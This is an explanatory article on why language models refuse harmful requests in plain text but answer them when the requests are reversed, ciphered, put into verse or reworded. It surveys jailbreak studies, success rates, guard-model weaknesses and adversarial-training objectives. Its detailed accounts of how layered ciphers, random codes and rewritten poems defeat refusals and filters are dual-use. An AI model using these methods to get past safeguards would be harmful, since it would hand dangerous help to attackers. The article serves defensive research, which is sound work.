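# Training language models on flipped, encoded, poetic and reworded attack prompts

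## What does it mean to train a model on transformed prompts?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. But a model that refuses a request in plain English sometimes answers it when the user spells it backwards, writes it in a code, puts it into verse or rewords it. Developers address this weakness by training the model on transformed prompts. They collect or generate altered requests, pair each one with the response the model should have given, and train the model on the pairs. They can also train a separate filter on the same material.

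### How a model comes to refuse

Developers build a model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes pretraining as feeding the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. For text, the training program cuts a passage off at some point and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it) to make the true next word more probable. The resulting base model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and quite a few codes, because all of these occur on the internet, but pretraining does not teach it to decline requests.

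Supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training, trains the base model further on a chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and is trained towards those that earn a higher reward. When the reward is based on people's judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Direct preference optimization, a newer variant, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Safety training is the part of post-training that deals with harm, and it uses requests paired with refusals and comparisons in which the refusal is preferred to the helpful answer.

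A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) took prompts that the model refused, modified them, and checked whether the model then gave on-topic answers to the originals. They sorted the results by hand into refusals, harmful on-topic answers and unclear cases. Coded prompts produce many unclear cases, since a model that misreads the code neither refuses nor helps.

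The usual summary number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack prompts that a judge counts as having drawn a harmful response. The judge is normally another language model, and it can be very inaccurate. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their judge flagged between 61% and 70% of responses to harmless requests in plain language. A low ASR is also ambiguous, because a model that refuses everything scores perfectly. Zhang and colleagues therefore subtract the refusal rate on matched harmless prompts from the refusal rate on harmful ones, and call the difference the harm gap.

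Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks prompts or responses and can block them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic built for its Claude models. A first stage that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that uses more. The system evaluates each response together with its prompt, because an answer in code words can look harmless by itself. In a trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues write that no defence is perfectly robust.

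### Four ways to change a request

A transformation changes the form of a request but keeps its intent. A flip changes the order of letters or words, so "How do I bake bread?" can become "?daerb ekab I od woH". An encoding replaces characters with others by a fixed rule. For example, ROT13 moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, which gives "Ubj qb V onxr oernq?" A poetic transformation turns the request into a poem, perhaps a few lines about a cold oven and a bowl of flour that end by asking for the method. A semantic rewrite rewords the request in ordinary language, such as "What are the steps for turning flour, water and yeast into a loaf?"

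A short program can apply a flip or an encoding and undo it exactly. Verse and semantic rewrites need a human or machine writer, and the meaning can change in the rewriting. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, accept some change in meaning as inherent in turning a prompt into verse. This complicates training because a response that suited the original request may not suit a poem that asks for something slightly different.

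### Why safety training misses them

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for jailbreaks, and most later work starts from them.

*Jailbroken* attributes some successful attacks to competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. One attack asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence of agreement. Instruction training penalises refusing such a harmless request. Once the reply begins with agreement, a refusal would be unlikely to come next in the pretraining text, so the model goes on to answer. This attack drew harmful answers from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, on 22% of 32 test requests. When the researchers changed the required opening to "Hello!", the figure fell to 6%.

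Mismatched generalization occurs when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not. Pretraining data are far larger and more varied than safety data, so there are bound to be forms of text that a model can read but in which it was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The standard example is Base64, which is commonly used to write computer data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the test requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64, and to 3% in plain English. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave harmful answers to only 3% in Base64, but 91% of its replies were unclear. It mostly could not read the code, so it lacked the ability that made GPT-4 vulnerable.

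This explanation is somewhat tentative for two reasons. Wei and colleagues had no access to the training data of either company whose models they tested, so their evidence is indirect. Their own example also involves more than this explanation covers. The rate for GPT-4 was 34% with both the request and the reply in Base64, but only 9% with just the request encoded and 6% with just the reply encoded. They take this to mean that a partly written Base64 reply leads the model to continue it, much as the cheerful opening does.

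Encodings are the clearest case of mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues put ROT13, Morse code and leetspeak (letters replaced by similar-looking digits and symbols) there, and Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, do the same with ciphers. Flips belong there too, though the best-known flipping method, FlipAttack, adds role-play and worked examples to the reversed text, and the taxonomy accordingly lists it under both failure modes. Bisconti and colleagues treat verse as a stylistic disguise and place it under mismatched generalization. (*Jailbroken* does include an attack labelled "poems", but that one asks for poems on unrelated subjects next to an answer in prose, so its results have no bearing on requests in verse.)

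The classifications differ on semantic rewrites. *Jailbroken* counts replacing a sensitive word with a synonym as mismatched generalization. Peláez-González and colleagues assign paraphrase to a third category, lack of robustness, meaning regions that safety training covered too thinly. They put persuasive rewordings under competing objectives. The difference between "not covered" and "thinly covered" looks like a matter of degree, and more training examples are the obvious remedy for both. Persuasion is harder to remedy this way, because Wei and colleagues trace competing objectives to what the training optimises and not to gaps in the data.

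*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) still sorts attacks by the same two failure modes, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) repeats the diagnosis that safety training relies on limited data and tends to overfit to its patterns. The 2023 analysis also warned that each more capable model can read more codes, so the region to cover keeps growing. Wei and colleagues concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a guard model that cannot decode Base64 cannot flag a harmful request written in it.

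### The training objective

Training on transformed prompts tries to extend the safety data into the uncovered region. Written out, developers look for weights θ that solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,L(\theta;\,T(x_i),\,y_i)\,\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a request, $T$ is a transformation drawn at random from a chosen set $\mathcal{T}$, and $y_i$ is the desired response to $x_i$. The loss $L$ is small when the model gives $y_i$ a high probability given $T(x_i)$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the random draws of $T$. The formula is the same for a guard model, except that $y_i$ is "block" or "allow".

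A transformed prompt should get the response $y$ that suits the original prompt $x$. A reversed request for a bread recipe should get the recipe, and a reversed harmful request should get the refusal that the plain version gets. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaking as a failure of invariance, in which the intent stays the same but the changed wording moves the model away from refusal. The training data also has to include harmless pairs. If every reversed prompt in training is harmful, a model can reach a low loss by refusing all reversed text.

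This objective is an average, so it can hide a severe weakness to one transformation. Suppose $\mathcal{T}$ contains twenty equally weighted transformations, and the trained model handles nineteen perfectly but always fails on the last. Its overall failure rate is only 5%, but an attacker who finds the last transformation succeeds every time.

Worst-case adversarial training aims at exactly this problem. (The plain term "adversarial training" covers both approaches, which causes some confusion.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it its standard form, for programs that classify images:

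$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and their labels, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, in their case tiny adjustments to the pixels. For each image, the inner step searches for the change δ that most increases the current model's loss. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and the search starts again with the new weights. If the final loss is close to zero, no change in $\mathcal{S}$ can fool the model, a guarantee that averaging over a fixed collection cannot give.

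The guarantee holds only if the search finds the worst change or something close to it. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points on some images and kept reaching similar losses, which is good evidence that it does, but not proof. The loss also has to become small, and on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, their model classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only changes in $\mathcal{S}$.

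For language, that edge is the main difficulty. A developer with a list of twenty codes could try them all on each request and train on the most damaging one, but nobody can list every poem or every rewording. Researchers usually make small changes to the embeddings (the numerical form in which a model takes in words) instead. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that existing methods address only one of two sources of error. These methods try to find the worst change near each training example, but the examples themselves cover natural language poorly. A request in the past tense gets through because of this poor coverage, since it is an ordinary sentence that lies outside the training data.

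So the average objective supports only a statistical guarantee, which covers requests and transformations drawn in the same way as the training data. The worst-case objective can support a guarantee for every member of a set, provided that someone can define the set and search it. Neither guarantee covers attacks outside that distribution or set. The survey *Optimization Problems for Machine Learning* (2019) likewise says that adding adversarial examples to training data gives no guarantee against new kinds of attack. Experiments are needed to find out whether robustness carries over to them anyway.

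### Four levels of transfer

Robustness that a model gains from some attacks and shows against others is called transfer, and the word covers tests of very different difficulty. It helps to keep four levels apart:

1. New requests under a trained transformation. The model has trained on reversed questions about bread and meets a reversed question about soup.
2. A new variant in a trained family. It has trained on ROT13 and meets Morse code.
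3. An untrained family. It has trained only on codes and meets a poem.
4. An attacker who adapts, who studies the defended model and looks for whatever still works.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark that tests defences separately on new requests and on new variants of an attack. For ciphers, the training attacks used the Caesar cipher or ASCII character codes. One test used those same ciphers on requests that had not appeared in training, and another used Morse code. A high score on the Caesar test alone would show that a defence can recognise the Caesar cipher, a useful but modest result.

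Research on image models offers a formal counterpart to attack families left out of training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) defines an adversary as unforeseen if it can use every attack the defender trained against and others as well. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) had already found that the image defences of the time offered little robustness to unforeseen attacks. This result does not settle the question for language models, which have a much broader grasp of their inputs, but it is a reason not to assume that training on some attack families protects them against others.

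Prompts that combine techniques do not fit neatly into these levels. In the 2023 tests on GPT-4, the cheerful opening alone succeeded on 22% of requests, a ban on the usual phrases of refusal on 25%, and the Base64 attack on 34%. Together they succeeded on 56%. A model might have trained on each technique in such a prompt but never on the combination. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* starts from the hypothesis that techniques a model resists one at a time can still succeed when combined.

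The adaptive attacker is the hardest test and the closest to real misuse. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines this attacker as one who adapts to the defense, and treats resistance to non-adaptive attacks as necessary but far from sufficient. Even a crude version of this attacker makes a large difference. Wei and colleagues counted a request as broken if any one of 28 ready-made attacks succeeded on it. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and every role-play attack on it failed, although it also refused a harmless question in the same role-play form. Yet at least one of the 28 attacks succeeded on each of the 32 requests.

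## Why do flipped and encoded prompts get past safety training?

Reversing the word order of the request "bake plain bread" gives "bread plain bake". Reversing the letters inside each word gives "ekab nialp daerb", and reversing the whole string gives "daerb nialp ekab". A Caesar cipher that moves each letter one place along the alphabet turns "bread" into "csfbe", and Base64 encoding turns it into "YnJlYWQ=". Replacing the Latin "a" in "bread" with the look-alike Cyrillic "а" leaves the word looking the same to a person, but the computer stores a different character.

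A language model reads text in chunks called tokens, which are often whole words. "Bread" is usually one token, while "daerb" breaks into fragments unrelated to bread. In *FlipAttack* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), reversing the letters of prompts increased their length from about 14 tokens to about 31, while reversing only the word order left it at 14. Most of these transformations therefore remove the words that a model learned to associate with refusal from its input, and the model has to reconstruct them.

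### Decode, then comply

An attack of this kind succeeds only if the model recovers the request from the altered text and then fails to apply the refusal that it would give to the plain version. As a formula:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{decode}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{decode})$$

Suppose, for illustration, that a small model decodes a certain cipher 5% of the time and complies with 80% of the harmful requests it decodes. The attack succeeds 0.05 × 0.80 = 4% of the time. A larger model decodes the same cipher 90% of the time and complies with half of the requests it decodes, so the attack succeeds 45% of the time. The larger model refuses more of the requests it understands, but the attack works on it about eleven times as often. The small model seemed safer only because it could rarely decode the cipher. If the developer then trains the larger model to comply with just 2% of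 decoded requests, the attack's success rate drops to 1.8%. At that compliance rate, better decoding can't raise it above 2%.

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, measured something close to both factors. In their framework, CipherChat, the user and the model exchange messages in a cipher. Human raters first checked 50 replies per cipher for naturalness and relevance. In a Caesar cipher, none of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies passed, while 94% of GPT-4's did. On a larger set of crime-related requests, 73% of GPT-4's Caesar cipher replies were unsafe.

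When prompts were written in ASCII codes, which represent each character as a number, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave valid replies 48% of the time and unsafe ones 37% of the time, compared with 100% and 68% for GPT-4. Dividing the unsafe rate by the valid rate suggests that GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with about 78% of the prompts it decoded and GPT-4 with about 68%. These are only estimates, because the two rates come from different samples. If they are right, GPT-4 was slightly better at refusing prompts it understood, and it gave more unsafe replies only because it decoded more prompts.

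Encoding was only part of why CipherChat worked, though. The prompts also contained role-play and examples of harmful answers. When Yuan and colleagues replaced those examples with harmless ones, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 73% to 26% for the Caesar cipher and from 68% to 2% for ASCII. GPT-4 also gave unsafe replies 71% of the time when the prompt only pretended to use a cipher and left everything in ordinary language. Mismatched generalization to unreadable text cannot explain that result, which looks more like a case of competing objectives. It is also a reason to be careful with any success rate reported for an "encoding attack".

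Decoding ability is also harder to measure than the formula suggests, because a model may refuse to decode. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) asked five models to decode texts without acting on them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet exactly recovered 99% of harmless texts in a Caesar cipher but only 64% of harmful instructions, and GPT-4o dropped from 90% to 76%. The harmless and harmful texts differed in other ways too, so refusal may not explain the whole gap, but harmless text is still the better test of what a model can decode.

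Pretraining seems to largely determine which ciphers a model can decode. In the same study, all five models failed almost completely on the Bacon cipher, which spells each letter as a group of five symbols. The rule is simple, but the cipher is rare in pretraining data and makes a text about eight times as long in tokens.

### FlipAttack and two explanations for it

Liu and colleagues tested their flipping attack on eight models from 2023 and 2024, using 520 harmful requests and a single attempt at each. With GPT-4 as the judge, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 79%, 22 percentage points above the best of 15 other attacks. The ASR ranged from 27.5% for Llama 3.1 405B to 94% for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral 8x22B. The researchers used different flipping modes and accompanying instructions for different models, so the 79% average is for an attack fitted to its targets. The flipped prompts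 also got past four small open guard models and OpenAI's moderation service about 98% of the time.

One explanation is that language models tend to understand text from left to right because they learn by predicting each token from the ones before it. A disturbance at the start of a sentence would therefore interfere with their understanding more than one at the end. On this account, flipping disturbs the reading of the whole sentence because it puts the text that used to follow each word or letter in front of it.

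To test this, they took 100 harmless prompts and added a string of random characters of equal length either before or after each one. They then measured perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ is the probability the model gave to token $x_i$ after reading the earlier tokens. Across three language models and four guard models, perplexity averaged 75 for the clean prompts, 477 with the noise on the right and 816 with the noise on the left.

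The difference is large, but perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is a poor measure of how well a model understands it. In the same paper, harmful requests had an average perplexity of 50 in plain English and 10 in Base64. Liu and colleagues read low perplexity as a sign that guard models can easily understand a prompt, but these models probably did not understand Base64 better than English. Base64 probably scored lower because encoded text uses a small set of characters in regular patterns, which makes the next character easier to predict. The noise test also used harmless prompts, so it did not measure whether noise on the left makes a refusal less likely.

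A simpler explanation, which Liu and colleagues also mention, is that the training data probably contain very few reversed instructions. Flipping would then be an ordinary case of mismatched generalization, with little need for a theory about reading direction. This explanation also covers encodings such as the Caesar cipher, which worked on GPT-4 without changing the order of the text.

Their other measurements mostly support the simpler explanation, at least for the attacked models. When asked to restore flipped harmless sentences, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the originals at a rate of 99.5% and GPT-4 Turbo at 95%. The attack succeeded on 88% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 94% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, so it worked very well on models that could easily read the text. Of the flipping modes, reversing the word order had the highest average success rate, at 66%. This mode leaves every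 word intact, and the researchers suggest that it did well because it is easy to undo. It still puts the end of the sentence first, so the result does not rule out their theory, but how easily the text could be decoded seems to have mattered more than how heavily it was disguised.

The left-to-right explanation may apply better to guard models, which get no instruction to restore the text and have to classify it as it stands. But a lack of reversed examples in a guard's training data would produce the same failure. This simpler explanation is also an inference, because outsiders cannot see the safety data. A better test would compare refusal rates on harmful requests with the disturbance on the left and on the right, before and after training on reversed text.

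In two of the eight models, the ability to restore flipped text did not match the attack's success rate. Llama 3.1 405B restored flipped sentences at a rate of 90% when given worked examples, but FlipAttack succeeded on only 27.5% of requests, so the model mostly still refused after decoding them. Mixtral 8x22B restored sentences at a rate of only 39% with examples and 5% without, yet the attack succeeded 94% of the time. Mixtral's prompt included examples that showed parts of the request in readable form, so its 94% figure is probably weak evidence about flipped text itself.

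### Known ciphers and new ones

If missing data is the main problem, then a cipher should lose its force once developers add it to safety training. Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, looked for this pattern by measuring decoding and attack success side by side. They used 50 harmful requests and four models. These are some of their results for GPT-4o, a leading model at the time:

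| Transformation | Requests fully decoded | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 100% | 10% |
| ROT13 | 98% | 24% |
| Leetspeak | 92% | 24% |
| Letters reversed in each word | 94% | 40% |
| Newly devised word substitution | 98% | 40% |

GPT-4o could read all five ciphers about equally well, so their success rates differed because of how often the model complied after decoding. Handa and colleagues infer that safety training already covered the well-known ciphers, because the success rates for these were lower than in earlier studies.

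The comparison with earlier studies is weaker than it looks. When Wei and colleagues encoded only the request, Base64 succeeded 9% of the time on GPT-4. That setup is closer to what Handa and colleagues did, so 10% is not a decline. The high rates in CipherChat came from prompts with role-play and harmful examples, so they are not comparable either.

The contrast within the new study is firmer. With the same model and the same requests, Base64 drew 5 harmful answers out of 50 and the new word substitution drew 20. ROT13 drew 12, and the gap between 12 and 20 could be due to chance. The pattern is weaker in the other models. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 46% of the Base64 requests, so if safety training covered Base64, it did not do so in every model. It seems likely that developers had covered some common ciphers in some models, but not new ciphers.

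Handa and colleagues also layered one cipher on top of another, and the results were what the product formula predicts. For GPT-4o, the best combination raised the attack's success rate from 40% to 78%, and the model still decoded 92% of the requests. The other three models could hardly decode the layered text, and layering did not make the attack stronger against them.

Some of their other results do not fit the formula in its simple form. With the letters of each word reversed, Gemini 1.5 Flash fully decoded 8% of the requests but gave harmful answers to 66%. Written out in full, the probability of a harmful answer has two terms:

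$$P(\text{harm}) = P(D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(\text{harm}\mid \text{not } D)$$

$D$ stands for decoding. The second term is zero only if $D$ means "recovers enough of the request to answer it", and a test of complete decoding requires more than that. Handa and colleagues read the responses and saw models decode part of a sentence and guess the rest, as a person can with "b_ke pl__n br__d". Guessing may not account for all of the second term, because the researchers also added a sentence to each request to nudge the model towards a harmful answer. With that sentence and no cipher, requests succeeded 66% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tested.

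### Why no list of encodings is complete

Developers could respond by collecting every known cipher. Huang (2024), in *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, explains why the collection would never be finished. He considers transformations $f$ that have an inverse, meaning a rule $f^{-1}$ that restores the original text, so that $f^{-1}(f(s)) = s$ for any string $s$. Applying several of them in a row gives another transformation with an inverse, which undoes the steps in the opposite order:

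$$g(s) = f_3(f_2(f_1(s))), \qquad g^{-1}(t) = f_1^{-1}(f_2^{-1}(f_3^{-1}(t)))$$

For example, reversing "bread" gives "daerb", and a Caesar shift of one then gives "ebfsc". Shifting back and reversing again restores "bread".

Huang starts from 20 transformations, which allow 380 ordered pairs and 6,840 ordered triples of different transformations. Some combinations duplicate others, such as reversing then shifting and shifting then reversing, and some steps make no sense after others. Huang still counts thousands of valid combinations of two or three steps. Simple letter substitution adds far more, because 26 letters can be rearranged in 26! ways, or about 4 × 10²⁶. There is no limit to the number of codes that replace letters with numbers of any length.

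An attacker who tries many random combinations needs only one to work. If each combination succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is about 93% for $p$ = 10% and $n$ = 25. Huang tried 25 random combinations per request on five models from 2024 and reported success rates between 84% and 91%, although single attempts had low success rates.

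The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, it will report at least one success in 25 attempts about 72% of the time, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. Huang used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, so his figures may be too high.

In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) used a new random code for each attempt and taught it to the model through examples in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues had tried a random alphabet in 2023 and found that it did not work, even with more than ten examples. Huang and colleagues got harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 86% of 320 requests, with up to 20 attempts at each. They had people review every response that the automatic judge had marked unsafe.

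They could also adjust a code's difficulty by changing how many letters it replaced. On the smaller models, replacing few letters left the text readable and the models refused, while replacing many made the replies incoherent. The attack worked best in between, and stronger models were vulnerable to harder codes. The two-factor formula produces this peak if harder codes make a model less likely to decode the prompt but more likely to comply once it has. With invented values for an easy, a medium and a hard code, the products might be 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 5%, 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% and 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 5%.

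Huang and colleagues propose "computational overload", as an alternative to mismatched generalization, to explain why compliance rises with difficulty. The model has to translate the prompt, work out an answer and detect harm at the same time, and they suggest that hard translation leaves too little capacity for the rest. In support, they show that accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, falls steadily as the codes get harder. This is suggestive, but harder codes are also further from anything in the safety data, so a gap in that data would also make compliance rise with difficulty. Both explanations could be partly right.

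Their experiment with guard models complicates the usual advice that a guard should be as capable as the model it protects. Without a guard, the attack succeeded on 74% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using GPT-4o-mini as a guard lowered this by 9 percentage points and blocked 12% of harmless requests. Claude 3 Haiku brought it close to zero, but only by blocking 96% of harmless requests. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded itself, it blocked no harmless requests but lowered the success rate by only 10 percentage points. Being able to read a code was not enough for a guard to recognize harmful requests written in it. Blocking everything that looks encoded would also block harmless uses, which is where Zhang and colleagues found the largest differences between models.

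Training on codes may still work even though no training set can include every code. A model might learn to judge any decoded request as it would judge the same request in plain text. One way to check is to train a defence on the Caesar cipher and test it against Morse code.

### Models of 2026

Newer models are better at decoding prompts. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude models multiple-choice science questions inside 28 jailbreak prompts, 19 of which used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33% of its normal performance. Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, lost under 8% when it could reason at length. In a review of transcripts, Opus 4.5 decoded several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. The Anthropic researchers measured how well the models answered, not whether they complied with harmful requests,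 so the study bears only on the first factor. Still, it means developers can rely less and less on models failing to decode a prompt.

The 2026 evidence on the second factor is thinner and mixed. Rivasseau (2026), in *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, reports from five samples per model that some newer models follow invented letter substitutions where older ones produced gibberish, and that requiring a model to reason before it answers blocks the attack. Reasoning first plausibly works because the model writes out the request in plain English, which safety training covers. It would also ease an overload, since the model no longer has to translate and judge the request at the same time. It doesn't help a guard model that sees only the coded messages.

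*Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) compares two ways of turning harmful requests into mathematics. Encodings produced by fixed rules succeeded on at most 3.1% of requests to Claude. When another language model rewrote the requests as coherent mathematical problems, the rate reached 57.2%. Mathematical notation alone therefore does not explain why the rewritten requests got past Claude's refusals. Claude's safety training seems to protect against some disguises that a short program can apply, but not against those that a person or language model has to compose.

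## Why do poems and rewrites get past safety training?

In verse, the question "How do I bake bread?" might come out like this:

> The oven sleeps. The flour fills its bowl,
> with yeast and salt and water by its side.
> Now tell me, step by step, what makes a whole
> and fragrant loaf from what these four provide.

Someone could also reword it: "I have flour, yeast, salt and water. What do I do with them to end up with a loaf?" Any reader of English understands both versions without a key. Both use ordinary words and sound grammar, so a filter that looks for odd characters or improbable strings won't flag them. Yet both leave out "bake" and "bread", the words that name the request most directly, much as an encoding removes the words that a model associates with refusal.

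Nearly every model can read a reworded prompt, unlike a cipher, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the model complies. Poems are easier to read than ciphers but harder than rewordings, because a model may take a metaphor literally or miss the request. Decoding a cipher also recovers the original words, which a model reading a poem doesn't see unless it paraphrases the poem for itself.

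*LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) distinguishes two failures that look alike in the output. In a refusal failure, the model recognises the request as harmful but answers anyway. In semantic evasion, the harmful intent doesn't appear in a form that triggers a refusal. Poems and rewrites seem to work mainly by semantic evasion, though the evidence is indirect and some of the attacks below probably involve both.

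### The poetry experiments

The best-known evidence comes from Bisconti and colleagues at Icaro Lab, an Italian research group. They wrote 20 poems in English and Italian, each a short scene that ended in an explicit instruction. The poems covered chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers (eight poems), cyberattacks (six), manipulation (three) and loss of control over AI systems (three). The researchers sent each poem once to each of 25 models from nine companies, at default settings. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 62%.

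Twenty poems are a small sample, so the researchers also had the language model DeepSeek-R1 turn 1,200 harmful prompts into verse, using one fixed instruction and five of the hand-written poems as style examples. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the consortium MLCommons with 100 prompts in each of 12 hazard categories. All 25 models received both versions, which produced about 60,000 responses. The attack success rate was 8.08% for prose and 43.07% for verse, 5.3 times as high.

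Three language models judged each response by majority vote. Five people then labelled 600 of the responses, producing 2,100 labels, and Bisconti and colleagues report strong agreement between the people and the judges. All three judges were also among the 25 target models, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, also wrote the converted poems. This overlap is not ideal, but a judge that scored its own answers too leniently would distort the ranking of models more than the gap between prose and verse.

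The companies differ enormously:

| Company | ASR in prose | ASR in verse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% | 7.3 |
| Mistral AI | 21.9% | 70.7% | 3.2 |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| Qwen | 6.3% | 62.2% | 9.8 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1% | 52.2% | 8.6 |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% | 5.6 |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% | 2.9 |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% | 2.5 |

Bisconti and colleagues report in their abstract that verse raises the ASR to as much as 18 times the prose rate, but in their introduction they put the maximum at three times. The figure of 18 fits only Qwen3-Max, whose ASR rose from 2.93% to 55.44%. Its very low prose rate inflates the ratio, and the next highest ratio for any model was about 11. The figure of three matches no maximum in their tables, and the ratios for seven of the nine companies exceed it. The overall ratio of 5.3 is a better summary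 than either figure.

The paper's title calls the attack "universal", which overstates the results for the converted poems. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave unsafe answers less often when prompts were in verse (0.60%) than in prose (2.27%), and GPT-5 nano's rate barely changed.

The hand-written poems drew far more unsafe answers from models that mostly resisted the converted ones. Claude Opus 4.1 gave unsafe answers to 35% of the hand-written poems and 5% of the converted ones. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 50% and 9%. In German broadcaster DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, explains the gap by saying that people still write better poetry. He may be right, but the study gives no prose baseline for the 20 hand-written poems. Their requests may have been easier to get answered in any form, so the 62% figure can't show how much of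 the effect came from the verse. The researchers also withheld the poems for security reasons, so outsiders can't compare the two sets.

Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models resist poems better, possibly because they fail to work out the metaphors. If so, a poem works somewhat like a cipher. On the hand-written poems, the ASR was 0% for GPT-5 nano, 5% for GPT-5 mini and 10% for GPT-5, a difference of two poems between the smallest and the largest. The results on the converted poems don't support a general rule that smaller models are more resistant. The ASR was 23% for gpt-oss-20b and 9% for the larger gpt-oss-120b, and Qwen3-32B did worse than the larger Qwen3-Max.

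Reasoning before answering seems to help with ciphers and might help with verse too. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 had an ASR of 65% on the converted poems, compared with 39% for its reasoning version. But both had an ASR of 75% on the hand-written poems. All these rates are for models current in late 2025 and may not hold for their successors.

### Which part of a poem matters?

Turning prose into verse adds rhyme, metre and imagery, but it also changes length and vocabulary. A second study from the same lab, *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026), tried to separate these effects in one open-weight model, Qwen3-14B. It first confirmed the gap between prose and verse on the AILuminate prompts, where the attack success rate was 10.44% in prose and 46.92% in verse.

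They then took 30 pairs of prompts and changed one poetic device at a time, removing it from the poems and adding it to the prose. On average, a change flipped about 16% of outcomes in each direction. Removing rhyme from the poems turned 5 of 30 unsafe responses into refusals, and adding rhyme to the prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe responses. Five flips out of 30 are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 34%, so the experiment is too small to show which devices matter most. Some outcomes might also flip after any edit of similar size.

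The seven prose prompts are the most informative cases. To make them rhyme, the researchers had to replace words, and the words they replaced were the explicitly harmful ones. So they tested the effect of vocabulary by moving harmful terms out of the prose and into the poems. This consistently changed the outcomes, while substituting fairly neutral terms did not. In one example, the researchers removed poetic features one at a time, and the model refused only when almost none were left.

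For the bread poem, this would mean that "The oven sleeps" hardly matters, while replacing "bake bread" with a phrase about a fragrant loaf matters a good deal. Sorokoletova and colleagues draw a slightly different conclusion. They found no single device necessary or sufficient, and they attribute the effect to accumulated stylistic irregularities together with the loss of trigger words. But if much of the effect comes from vocabulary, poems and plain rewrites exploit largely the same weakness, and training on one should help somewhat against the other.

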